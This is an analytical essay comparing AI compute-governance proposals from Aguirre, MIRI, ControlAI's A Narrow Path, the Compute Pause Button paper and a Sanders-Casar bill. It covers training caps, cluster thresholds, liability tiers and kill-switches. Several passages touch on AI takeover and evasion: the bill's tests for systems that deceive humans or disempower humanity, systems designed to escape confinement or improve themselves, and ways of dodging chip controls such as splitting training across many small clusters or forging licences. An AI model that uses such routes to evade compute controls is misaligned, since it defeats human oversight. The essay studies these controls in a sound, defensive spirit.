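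Aguirre relies mostly on liability law, followed by safety regulation, to steer companies towards tool AI. The caps are not his main defence against AGI. He thinks a limit on computation would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI capable of disrupting civilisation, and his own limits are high.

Aguirre proposes strict, joint and several liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strict liability would make developers responsible for harm even if they had been careful, as the law already does for people who handle explosives or keep wild animals. Joint and several liability would make every company that contributed to the system responsible and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. These rules would apply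 to the companies that create and host a model, not to the people who use it.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by qualifying for any one of five exemptions, or safe harbours:

- The system is small, with training and running figures below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. That means no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s.
- It is weak, performing below the level of human experts at its intended tasks.
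- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, and could do very little without direct human involvement even after modest changes.
- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, such as a mathematical proof or an analysis showing negligible expected harm.

Credible figures for computation would be enough for the first exemption. The others would require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

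A company that wants to use AI to develop medicines could build an autonomous general scientist that plans its own research and orders its own experiments, and accept strict liability for whatever the system does. It could instead keep ordinary liability by building a narrow program that designs molecules, or a general adviser that leaves every action to chemists. All three might use the same number of chips, so a hardware limit would apply equally to them, but the difference in liability gives the company a reason to choose one of the two tools over the autonomous scientist.

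Aguirre wants to begin with liability because it is quick. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, while legislators could clarify who is liable without first writing detailed technical standards. Courts could also order a company to stop a dangerous project before any harm occurred. But he doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run, and he would add a system of risk tiers:

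| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a permanent kill-switch |
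| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Computation affects a system's classification only at the top tier. Aguirre describes GPT-4 as strong only in generality and AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1, although GPT-4 took far more computation to train. He classes o3 as strong in intelligence, and it is also general, which would put it in RT-2. It would move up to RT-3 if developers could easily get it to carry out long tasks without supervision. Open models get no exemption, and regulators would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. A company that released a capable general model openly would therefore find it hard to claim that the model was passive.

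The exemption for small systems is the weakest part of the liability scheme. It applies even to a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, if it stays below 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP limit. If better algorithms made it possible to build AGI within these limits, its developer would face only ordinary liability. The tiers would still require official approval, but Aguirre proposed liability first because regulation may take too long. He could fix this by exempting only small systems that lack at least one of the three properties, though small developers would then have to do more than report two numbers.

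Liability is also a limited safeguard against the worst outcomes. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and one that is sure its system is safe may not worry about the penalty. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that large AI companies can easily afford, so he wants executives to be personally at risk. That might work in countries with such a law, but an AGI developer could move to a country without one, as Aguirre warns companies would do under a national prohibition. Until countries agreed on common safety rules, the main constraint there would be the international caps, which he doesn't expect to prevent AGI.

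## Plans that cap training but set no cluster size

A government could cap the computation used to train a model without deciding how many chips make a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments temporarily stop any training run above an agreed amount of computation. One of its eight authors is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The paper discusses each enforcement method but doesn't say how many chips would trigger it.

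### Where the 10^25 FLOP figure comes from

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP once, as an example of the ceilings that other proposals use, and say that crossing such a ceiling would trigger "higher scrutiny". In the same sentence they give 10^20 FLOP/s as an example of a limit on cluster capacity. They don't adopt or justify either figure. The first probably comes from the EU's AI Act, which they cite as a precedent, and the second matches Executive Order 14110. However, *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, lists their plan as a strict prohibition on training above 10^25 FLOP, with no hardware limit.

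The two examples wouldn't work well together. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below 10^20 FLOP/s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so an authority that monitored only larger clusters could miss training runs that exceed the cap.

A strict cap at 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out the largest training runs of 2025, which used about fifty times as much compute, but would have allowed DeepSeek-V3.

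Al Ramiah and colleagues want to limit computation because regulators can count it before a model is finished, whereas the risks of advanced AI are hard to estimate. Aviation engineers can estimate risks from past accidents and known kinds of failure, but advanced AI has no such record, and tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which both affect how fast a cluster can train a model, but decided that these were too complicated and variable to use as triggers for a pause.

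An expert panel would regularly revise the cap using a broad set of capability tests, because any fixed cap is expected to go out of date as algorithms improve. For example, if a score that once took 10^25 FLOP of training now took 3 × 10^24, the panel might lower the cap to match, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is a reasonable way to keep a cap up to date, but it provides no way to set the initial cap, and the cap would fall only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

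### Enforcing the cap through the chips

The quickest technical control to introduce is offline licensing. Each chip needs a new licence once it has used its budget of FLOP, much as clusters do under Aguirre's governor. The licence can arrive on physical media, so the method works even for a cluster with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could introduce it within a year by updating the chips' firmware, the software that controls the hardware. They warn that a well-funded owner might tamper with the firmware or forge licences.

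Suppose an authority licenses 10,000 H100s for 10^21 FLOP each, which is about a month's work per chip at 40% utilisation. Together the licences allow 10^25 FLOP. If one company holds them all, the authority can see that the company might be approaching the cap. If forty companies hold 250 chips each and secretly train one model together, no single licence looks suspicious. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this task splitting, and concede that a limit on each chip can't prevent it. The additional measures they suggest include "cluster size limits", again without a figure.

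A more ambitious design would count the computation used to make a model. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor. Whenever the chip passed on an intermediate result, it would attach a receipt for the operations behind that result. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, whoever owned the chips. This could enforce a training cap without a cluster-size threshold. The hardware doesn't exist yet, and its proposers expect it to need several years of research.

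The paper also discusses "fixed sets", which limit how many chips can communicate or how quickly. Limiting the number of chips would require regulators to set a maximum cluster size. The paper says a bandwidth limit probably won't stay useful for long, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and got comparable results.

### Quotas, exports and inspections

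Governments would also limit the supply of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the annual production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on estimates of legitimate need. A factory that exceeded its chip quota could lose its licence or its access to essential equipment.

A quota limits the world's supply of new chips, but not who gets them. A company that bought a million H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Export licences could be more precise, because governments could cap the number of chips each foreign buyer receives. This would come close to a cluster limit, but it wouldn't apply to domestic sales, and the cap would depend on how far the exporting country trusted the buyer.

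Every high-performance chip would get an identifier at the factory, and a central register would record its owner, location and declared use. Cloud companies would run "know your customer" checks on anyone who wanted a lot of computing power. Auditors would visit large data centres, sometimes without warning. Governments could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

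*How to Catch a GPU* lists inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections among the plan's measures, but lists no method of finding hidden chips. That is slightly harsh, since Al Ramiah and colleagues briefly mention satellites and energy monitoring.

Most of these measures need their own hardware thresholds. Somebody has to decide which chips count as high-performance, how much cloud computing a customer can rent without an identity check, and how large a data centre must be before auditors visit. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave these decisions to regulators and international working groups. That is reasonable for a paper that presents itself as a framework, but it only postpones the choice of hardware thresholds.

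### The compute cap treaty of 2023

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty set two thresholds for the total computation used to develop a system, but no cluster size. From 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, and above 10^24 FLOP governments would prohibit development. MIRI's draft treaty later used the same upper figure but added the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, so we can't tell from the training cap alone whether a plan needs a chip count.

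The 2023 draft would require each country to report its large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it doesn't say how many chips in one place count as "large". It defines advanced hardware as chips that people can use to build systems above the lower threshold. That includes almost any AI chip, since a single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in about a month.

Another problem is that the definition of FLOP covers only 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training in 16-bit arithmetic or lower, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation in a modern training run. MIRI's rule of converting operations to a 16-bit equivalent avoids this.

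Countries would have to rehearse stopping a training run before it crossed the upper threshold or immediately afterwards. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the numbers. A future international agency could adjust the numbers or lift the prohibition if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries ratified it, but it would leave the inspection system to later negotiations.

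Miotti went on to include hardware limits in *A Narrow Path*, where his argument about breakout time depends on them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that takes a different approach. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of the bill, describe its prohibitions in terms of what an AI system can do. The summary has no threshold in chips, FLOP or FLOP/s. A system counts as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests:

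- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so;
- it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The bill, which has not become law, also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as Del Schlangen quotes it in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is hacking into computers. The list also includes deceiving humans, a system modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

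Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Sanders and Casar may not mind, since they want to pause advanced AI. But Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, so companies would need to know which ones it covers. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, Reason reports, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

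Leaving out a hardware threshold doesn't necessarily protect small owners, either. The bill would make it illegal to possess a prohibited system, so a person who downloaded a model capable of deceiving people and ran it on one server could break the law. A company that used 100,000 H100s for weather forecasts would not violate the ban on precursors. A chip count would instead exempt the server and cover the data centre. The bill's approach makes more sense if the downloaded model is dangerous, but an inspector couldn't tell that by looking at the server.

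The temporary pause on advanced AI has a similar problem, because Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't define "advanced". The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Since a model can't be tested before it is trained, the department might well need a compute threshold to decide who has to submit a plan.

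An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" by computing capacity, using the same figure of 10^20 operations as Executive Order 14110. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Leahy and Alfour object that a domestic ban on new data centres restricts only one part of the supply chain for superintelligence, and they would rather prohibit building superintelligence directly. Sanders's September bill is much closer to what they want than his March bill.

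A law could also limit AI by a single capability score, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and a developer could manipulate the score by choosing what to train the model on.

### Deciding which rooms to inspect

Leaving out a cluster size is attractive because no one has to justify allowing 16 chips but not 17. A university with 24 H100s is over MIRI's limit, but at 40% utilisation it would need about 33 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Under a training cap that high, there is little reason to make the university move its chips. A plan without a chip count also gives operators no reason to keep clusters just below a limit.

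This advantage depends on how governments enforce the cap. If they rely on offline licences, every chip needs one, including the university's. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP per chip, the university would have to renew its licences about once a month when its chips were busy, even though it could not realistically break the cap. Exempting small owners would require governments to set a chip-count threshold.

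If governments rely on inspections instead, the inspectors need to know where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under control. A training cap alone doesn't identify those places, because even one H100 would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 800 years. Inspectors could wait for evidence of a large run, such as a tip from an employee, but by then the developer might have nearly finished it. Owners also wouldn't know whether they had to declare their chips, and it would be hard to punish them for staying silent.

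The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear safeguards around a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. An equivalent quantity is harder to set for chips because the number needed to reach a training cap depends on how long they run. An authority would have to choose the longest run it considered realistic and assume a utilisation rate, then use the conversion formula to calculate a cluster size. For a 10^25 FLOP cap and a nine-month run, the result is roughly a thousand H100s.

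Nine months would be a somewhat arbitrary choice too. But a plan could put the formula in its rules instead of a fixed chip count, so the cluster threshold would fall automatically whenever an expert panel lowered the training cap. If the panel cut the cap to a third of its previous level, inspectors would start visiting clusters a third as large.

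## The thresholds compared in H100-equivalents

MIRI, ControlAI and Aguirre each cap training compute and set a size below which clusters go unmonitored. A plan's margin is the time its largest unmonitored cluster would need to break the training cap, calculated by dividing the cap by the cluster's speed. MIRI allows the fewest unmonitored chips but has the shortest margin, because its training cap is a thousand times lower than the others'.

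### Every hardware figure in one unit

The table divides each speed by 990 trillion FLOP/s, the 16-bit rating that MIRI's draft gives one H100. For example, 10^17 FLOP/s is about 101 H100-equivalents (10^17 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14)).

| Plan | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | What the figure attaches to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 7.9 × 10^15 | 8 | Chips outside monitored sites | Monitoring above this level |
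| MIRI | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Chips in one place or networked together | Monitored facility above this level |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | 101 | A data centre or cloud provider | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,010 | A cluster with fast connections | Regular permission from a governor |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,010 | One running model | Report |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | 10,100 | A data centre | Prohibited above this level |
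| Aguirre | 10^20 | 101,000 | One running model | Prohibited above this level |

The first row counts the book's eight GPUs as H100s, as its online supplement does. At $30,000 a chip, the lower thresholds range from about $240,000 to about $30 million of hardware.

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* confirms that the 10^17 FLOP/s licence is for "cloud service providers and data centres". It doesn't explain how to count a provider with several sites. A company with ten sites of fifty H100s each would have nearly five times the threshold in total, but each site would be below it. The brief sets no upper limit on hardware, so the 10^19 figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU*.

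The two prohibitions differ by a factor of ten when converted to H100s, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the limit in *A Narrow Path* covers a whole site and Aguirre's covers one running system.

### How long a cluster would need to break the cap

The calculation takes a cluster at each lower threshold and assumes that it runs at its full rated speed without stopping:

- MIRI, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP: **10^24 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years**
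- *Keep the Future Human*, with a cap of 10^27 FLOP: **10^27 ÷ 10^18 = 10^9 seconds, or 32 years**
- *A Narrow Path*, with a cap of 10^27 FLOP: **10^27 ÷ 10^17 = 10^10 seconds, or 317 years**

MIRI gets the same two years by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, at 50% utilisation, which halves it. The book sets no training cap, but eight H100s would take four years to reach MIRI's cap.

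Epoch AI considers nine months about the longest run that makes economic sense. To break the cap in that time, three clusters of the permitted size would have to work together under MIRI's draft, 43 under Aguirre's plan and 423 under *A Narrow Path*. MIRI compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so three such labs could break its cap between them. The draft would count their networked chips as one cluster, making the arrangement illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

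A long margin means little if the training cap is too high. The largest unlicensed cluster under *A Narrow Path* would need 317 years to perform 10^27 FLOP but only 116 days to perform 10^24, the level above which MIRI considers training too dangerous to allow. A cluster at Aguirre's threshold could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. If MIRI is right, the margin in *A Narrow Path* is about four months. If 10^27 FLOP is a safe cap, MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s is extremely cautious, since they would need 2,000 years to reach it.

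The order is the same for the lower training thresholds, at which a developer must start reporting a run or asking for permission. At full speed, a cluster at the hardware threshold would reach the lower training threshold in about a week under MIRI's draft, 116 days under Aguirre's plan and 3.2 years under *A Narrow Path*. The short time under MIRI's draft matters less here, because a run at 10^22 FLOP is legal if inspectors approve it.

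### How much of the disagreement comes from the cap

Rearranging the same calculation separates the two choices behind a hardware threshold:

**hardware threshold = training cap ÷ margin**

*A Narrow Path* has a cap 1,000 times higher than MIRI's and a margin 158 times longer, so its hardware threshold is 1,000 ÷ 158 ≈ 6.3 times higher. Aguirre's cap is also 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, but his margin is only 16 times longer, so his hardware threshold is 63 times higher. The higher caps alone would make both thresholds 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, but the longer margins reduce the difference.

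Aguirre and ControlAI have the same cap, so the tenfold difference between their lower thresholds comes entirely from the margin.

The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a plan could leave alone for each combination of cap and margin, at full 16-bit speed.

| Margin | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 43 | 430 | 43,000 |
| 2 years (MIRI) | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |
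| 20 years | 1.6 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 32 years (Aguirre) | 1 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 317 years (*A Narrow Path*) | 0.1 | 1 | 101 |

If *A Narrow Path* used MIRI's two-year margin, its licensing threshold would rise from 101 H100s to 16,000, which is more than the 10,100 the plan allows in any data centre. A data centre with 10,100 H100s would take 3.2 years at full speed to reach the plan's cap, longer than the two years MIRI's sixteen unmonitored chips would take to reach MIRI's cap.

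MIRI couldn't realistically use the other proposals' margins. Aguirre's would lower its limit to a single H100, and the one in *A Narrow Path* would lower it to a tenth of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so at the lower limit inspectors would have to deal with a large share of the world's gaming computers. A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP therefore requires either a short margin or a rule that covers home computers.

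It isn't clear whether Miotti and Aguirre chose their margins deliberately. MIRI calculated how long sixteen chips would take to reach its cap, and argues that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. The hardware figures in the other two plans are round powers of ten. Miotti's argument about breakout time concerns the largest legal data centre, not the largest unlicensed one, and Aguirre relies on a governor that can stop the chips before they reach the cap. Their long margins may be mostly a side effect of pairing a high cap with a fairly low threshold for oversight.

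*A Narrow Path* also requires licensed providers to track their hardware and check their customers' identities, which could help an investigator even when nobody is close to 10^27 FLOP. Raising its licensing threshold to 16,000 H100s would preserve MIRI's margin but lose most of this information.

### What the disagreement over the cap is about

An objection that sixteen chips is too strict is mainly an objection to the cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited all of them, while none had reached 10^27 FLOP.

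The caps also affect different developers. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for B200s. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars. MIRI's cap would stop a well-funded start-up, while the higher cap would stop only the few companies that can spend a billion dollars on a single model.

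MIRI compares choosing a cap to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It adds that people worried about job losses might also want a low cap, because even a small improvement on existing AI could matter to them.

The analogy is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but it doesn't determine how strict the limits should be. Aguirre and ControlAI also want to stop before superintelligence, yet they would permit training runs a thousand times larger. Settling the disagreement would take evidence that a comparison of chip counts can't provide, about what models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can do and how much better algorithms could improve them.

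### A two-year margin under a cap of 10^25

Keeping MIRI's margin and changing only the cap shows how much room a less strict plan could give small owners. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the figure that *How to Catch a GPU* lists for the Compute Pause Button, the calculation is:

**10^25 ÷ (6.31 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.58 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 160 H100-equivalents**

A university with 24 H100s and most start-ups could then leave their chips where they are. The threshold would still cover one of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks, equivalent to 182 H100s. It would also be higher than the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose training cap is a hundred times higher than this one's.

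The figure of 160 chips depends on the two-year margin used to calculate it. With the same cap of 10^25, Aguirre's margin gives ten chips and the margin in *A Narrow Path* gives one. Reaching the cap in nine months at 40% utilisation takes roughly a thousand chips. Lower utilisation accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the sixfold difference between 160 and a thousand, and the shorter run accounts for the rest. The margin can therefore matter as much as the cap, although it explains less of the gap between MIRI and the other plans.

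One way to choose a margin is by how long the plan has to last. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Leaving aside better algorithms and faster chips, ControlAI could raise its licensing threshold to 1,600 H100s and still be confident that no unlicensed cluster would reach 10^27 FLOP in that time. But the plan also requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. To keep an unlicensed cluster from reaching that level for 20 years, the hardware threshold would have to fall to 16 H100s, the same as MIRI's.

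### How precision and utilisation change the margins

Real training runs can be slower or faster than the full 16-bit speed assumed for convenience. The table keeps each threshold at its 16-bit rating and varies how the developer uses the chips.

| How the chips run | MIRI | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit at 20% utilisation | 10 years | 158 years | 1,584 years |
| 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 5 years | 79 years | 792 years |
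| 8-bit at 50% utilisation | 2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 4-bit at 50% utilisation, on Blackwell chips | 1 year | 16 years | 158 years |

The bottom row probably understates the safety margin, because developers rarely get the full theoretical gain from 4-bit arithmetic. A cautious regulator should still worry about this row most, particularly under MIRI's draft, where the margin falls to a year.

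The number of chips also depends on the arithmetic precision used to rate them. MIRI defines its H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, but the other two plans don't specify a precision. If a regulator used 8-bit ratings, the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* would fall from 101 H100s to 51, and Aguirre's threshold would fall from 1,010 to 505. If developers also trained in 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster running at 10^17 FLOP/s would still take 317 years to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP. They would reach it sooner if they trained at a lower precision than the regulator used to rate their chips.

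None of these assumptions changes the order of the three plans. Even if MIRI's cluster ran at 20% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and Aguirre's ran at 50% in 4-bit, MIRI's margin would be ten years and Aguirre's sixteen.

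## Registration, licensing and prohibition compared

How much a threshold burdens an owner depends on the duty attached to it. MIRI's draft treaty has a far lower hardware threshold than *A Narrow Path*, yet it would let a company keep 150,000 H100s in one building, which *A Narrow Path* would prohibit. A university with 24 H100s would probably have to move its chips under MIRI's draft, but it wouldn't need a hardware licence under *A Narrow Path*. The lightest duty is registration, which means declaring chips or a training run without needing permission.

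### Three owners under five plans

Suppose the university, a firm with 2,000 H100s and the company with 150,000 each keep all their chips in one building, on a fast network, in a country that has adopted the plan in full. The table shows what each would have to do about the hardware itself.

| Plan | University (24) | Firm (2,000) | Company (150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Accept monitoring, probably at another site | Accept monitoring | Accept monitoring |
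| MIRI | Declare the chips and probably move them | Declare the chips, admit inspectors and possibly move | Declare the chips and admit inspectors |
| *A Narrow Path* | Nothing | Get a data-centre licence | Break up the data centre |
| Aguirre | Nothing | Get regular permission from a remote governor | Get regular permission from a remote governor |
| Compute Pause Button | Register the chips and perhaps renew licences | The same, with possible audits | The same, with audits |

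A university with no obligations for its chips could still have to meet requirements for its models. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would need an Application License if its researchers made an existing model more capable. Aguirre counts a model's original training towards the total for any fine-tuned version. If the university fine-tuned an open model that had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would have to report the fine-tuned model, however little computing it had added.

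The proposals differ most in how they treat the firm. Under MIRI's draft, it might have to move its chips, depending on how secure the building is. Under *A Narrow Path*, the chips could stay, but the firm would have to check its customers' identities if it rented the chips out.

*How to Catch a GPU* also classes Aguirre's lower thresholds as licensing, but a governor has much more power than a licensing authority. To stop a licensed data centre, a regulator has to revoke the licence and then make the operator obey, whereas a governor only has to stop answering. A fault in the governor's system could therefore shut down a firm that had followed every rule.

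*A Narrow Path* would require the company to spread its chips over at least fifteen licensed sites, so about 140,000 of them would have to leave the building. Under Aguirre's plan, all the chips could stay, but no single AI system could run on more than about two-thirds of them. Of the three owners, only the company would have had to report its cluster under Executive Order 14110.

### What the owners could no longer run

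The training limits affect the three owners differently, because a large cluster reaches a given total of computation much sooner than a small one. The next table uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Total computation | University | Firm | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: MIRI requires approval | 4.9 days | 84 minutes | 67 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP: MIRI prohibits post-training | 49 days | 14 hours | 11 minutes |
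| 10^24 FLOP: MIRI prohibits all training | 16 months | 5.8 days | 1.9 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP: *A Narrow Path* requires a licence, Aguirre a report | 13 years | 58 days | 19 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP: both prohibit training | 1,300 years | 16 years | 78 days |

Under MIRI's draft, the firm could not legally train a model on all its chips for a week. Under the other two plans, it would need sixteen years to break the cap, so the cap would hardly matter to it. Its main burden would be the licence or the governor. The company's figure of 78 days applies to *A Narrow Path* only if it could train across all fifteen sites as efficiently as in one building, which is unlikely.

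*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presumes that any AI development that exceeds MIRI's training limits without authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. If a firm broke the limits by letting a training run go on for an extra day, it apparently couldn't defend itself by showing that the model was only meant to translate contracts.

MIRI would allow the company to run a single existing model on all 150,000 chips, as long as inspectors could see that it wasn't training a new one. Aguirre would not, because that would exceed his limit on running speed. He would, however, allow the company to train a far more powerful model than MIRI would.

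### Hardware bans and use bans

Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and existing AI systems. They want to prohibit superintelligence everywhere but regulate and monitor the precursors, because these are also useful for science, the economy and defence. For example, a weather service may want the same chips as an AI developer.

Aguirre's plan fits this distinction well, because it prohibits models and not owning chips. The 10^19 FLOP/s limit that *How to Catch a GPU* lists for *A Narrow Path* doesn't fit it. As Miotti describes the limit, a data centre could exceed it even if it only forecast the weather. This makes it a ban on hardware, although it restricts how much hardware is in one place and not how much anyone owns.

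MIRI's draft is harder to classify because it bans certain uses of chips inside monitored facilities and bans hardware outside them. Inside the facilities, its bans apply to training and research, and the commentary on the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies confirms that large data centres can stay in private hands. Outside them, having more than sixteen H100-equivalents together is illegal whatever the owner does with them.

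The draft treaty is even stricter towards countries that don't join. Only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A treaty can't normally bind a country that hasn't signed it, so members would have to enforce this rule from outside. Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the country's AI development. A university in a non-member country would face something close to a real chip ban. It might be unable to buy AI chips at all, and offering to let inspectors in wouldn't help unless its government joined.

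Owners in member countries would also face some risk. The same commentary from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that bringing chips together would make them easier to destroy, which might become necessary if a country kept violating the treaty. The university could then lose its 24 H100s because of its government's violations. The draft reduces this risk with a process for settling disputes first, but an owner might reasonably want a promise of compensation as well.

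*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds that only MIRI's agreement and the Pause Button paper include caps on chip production, which would apply before a chip is sold. If a cap made chips scarce, the university might not be able to afford more, even under a plan that didn't regulate small clusters.

### Who may exceed the limits, and who can change them

None of the three plans with a full set of thresholds gives private companies a general right to exceed the highest one. Under the draft treaty, a company could apply for an exception to the training limits, which would need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, or ten of its fifteen members. *A Narrow Path* reserves more advanced work for GUARD, its international laboratory. Aguirre proposes no such laboratory, and his caps would apply to everyone until countries agreed to lift them.

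One reader of the launch post for *A Narrow Path* described GUARD as a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with "a ban on competitors" and more attention to long-term stability. The reader thought companies might accept it more readily if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions to its models. That would give a company with 150,000 chips some stake in the project it was barred from competing with. But GUARD would then have investors who wanted it to release products quickly, and the plan is partly meant to avoid that pressure.

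Under the draft treaty, the agency's Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds or the size of a covered cluster if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council needs ten members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those voting, so six votes could be enough to approve a change.

If the Director-General cut the limit from sixteen H100s to eight, someone with twelve could be over it the same day. The draft gives owners 120 days to consolidate their chips when the treaty begins, but it isn't clear whether they would get as long after an emergency change. If they did, it would make sense for them to wait for the council's vote before moving any chips. Under MIRI's later agreement, the United States and China would both have to consent to a change, which would make the thresholds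 harder to raise or lower.

Aguirre would let each country adjust its caps at first, and later have the members of an international agency agree on them. *A Narrow Path* would also have regulators test what a model can do, so a model could become subject to stricter rules even if the thresholds stayed the same. A brief from ControlAI likewise proposes safety rules for models above certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". Capability tests help with models that are surprisingly capable for their size, but a firm couldn't work out its obligations from its chip inventory and training log alone.

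### National law or treaty

The firm could face a licensing requirement long before the university had to move anything. *A Narrow Path* starts with measures for countries to adopt immediately, and ControlAI wants existing national AI safety institutes to become independent regulators that can license developers. Aguirre would also start with national rules, in the United States. He describes some prohibitions as international, but this could mean that countries agree on the rules and each enforce them at home, without a world body enforcing them.

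MIRI's limits are meant to start with a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might take only about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft treaty also advises against smaller first steps that would only keep a shutdown possible, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. Scher and colleagues still include a staged route to their agreement, and they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

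The plan that would place the heaviest duty on the university is also the least likely to take effect soon. The company has more reason to worry about national action, because the pause in Aguirre's example could stop its largest training runs before any treaty.

### Graduated limits and categorical prohibitions

Aguirre contrasts his own plan, which raises its requirements in tiers, with *A Narrow Path*. He describes that plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body, with "clear categorical prohibitions rather than graduated restrictions". He endorses both plans.

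The two plans differ, but less sharply than it seems. Both start formal oversight of training at 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, so *A Narrow Path* is graduated too. Aguirre also says in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous AI development, such as systems that replicate and evolve, are designed to escape confinement, or can improve themselves without human help. Two of the three categorical bans in *A Narrow Path* prohibit much the same things.

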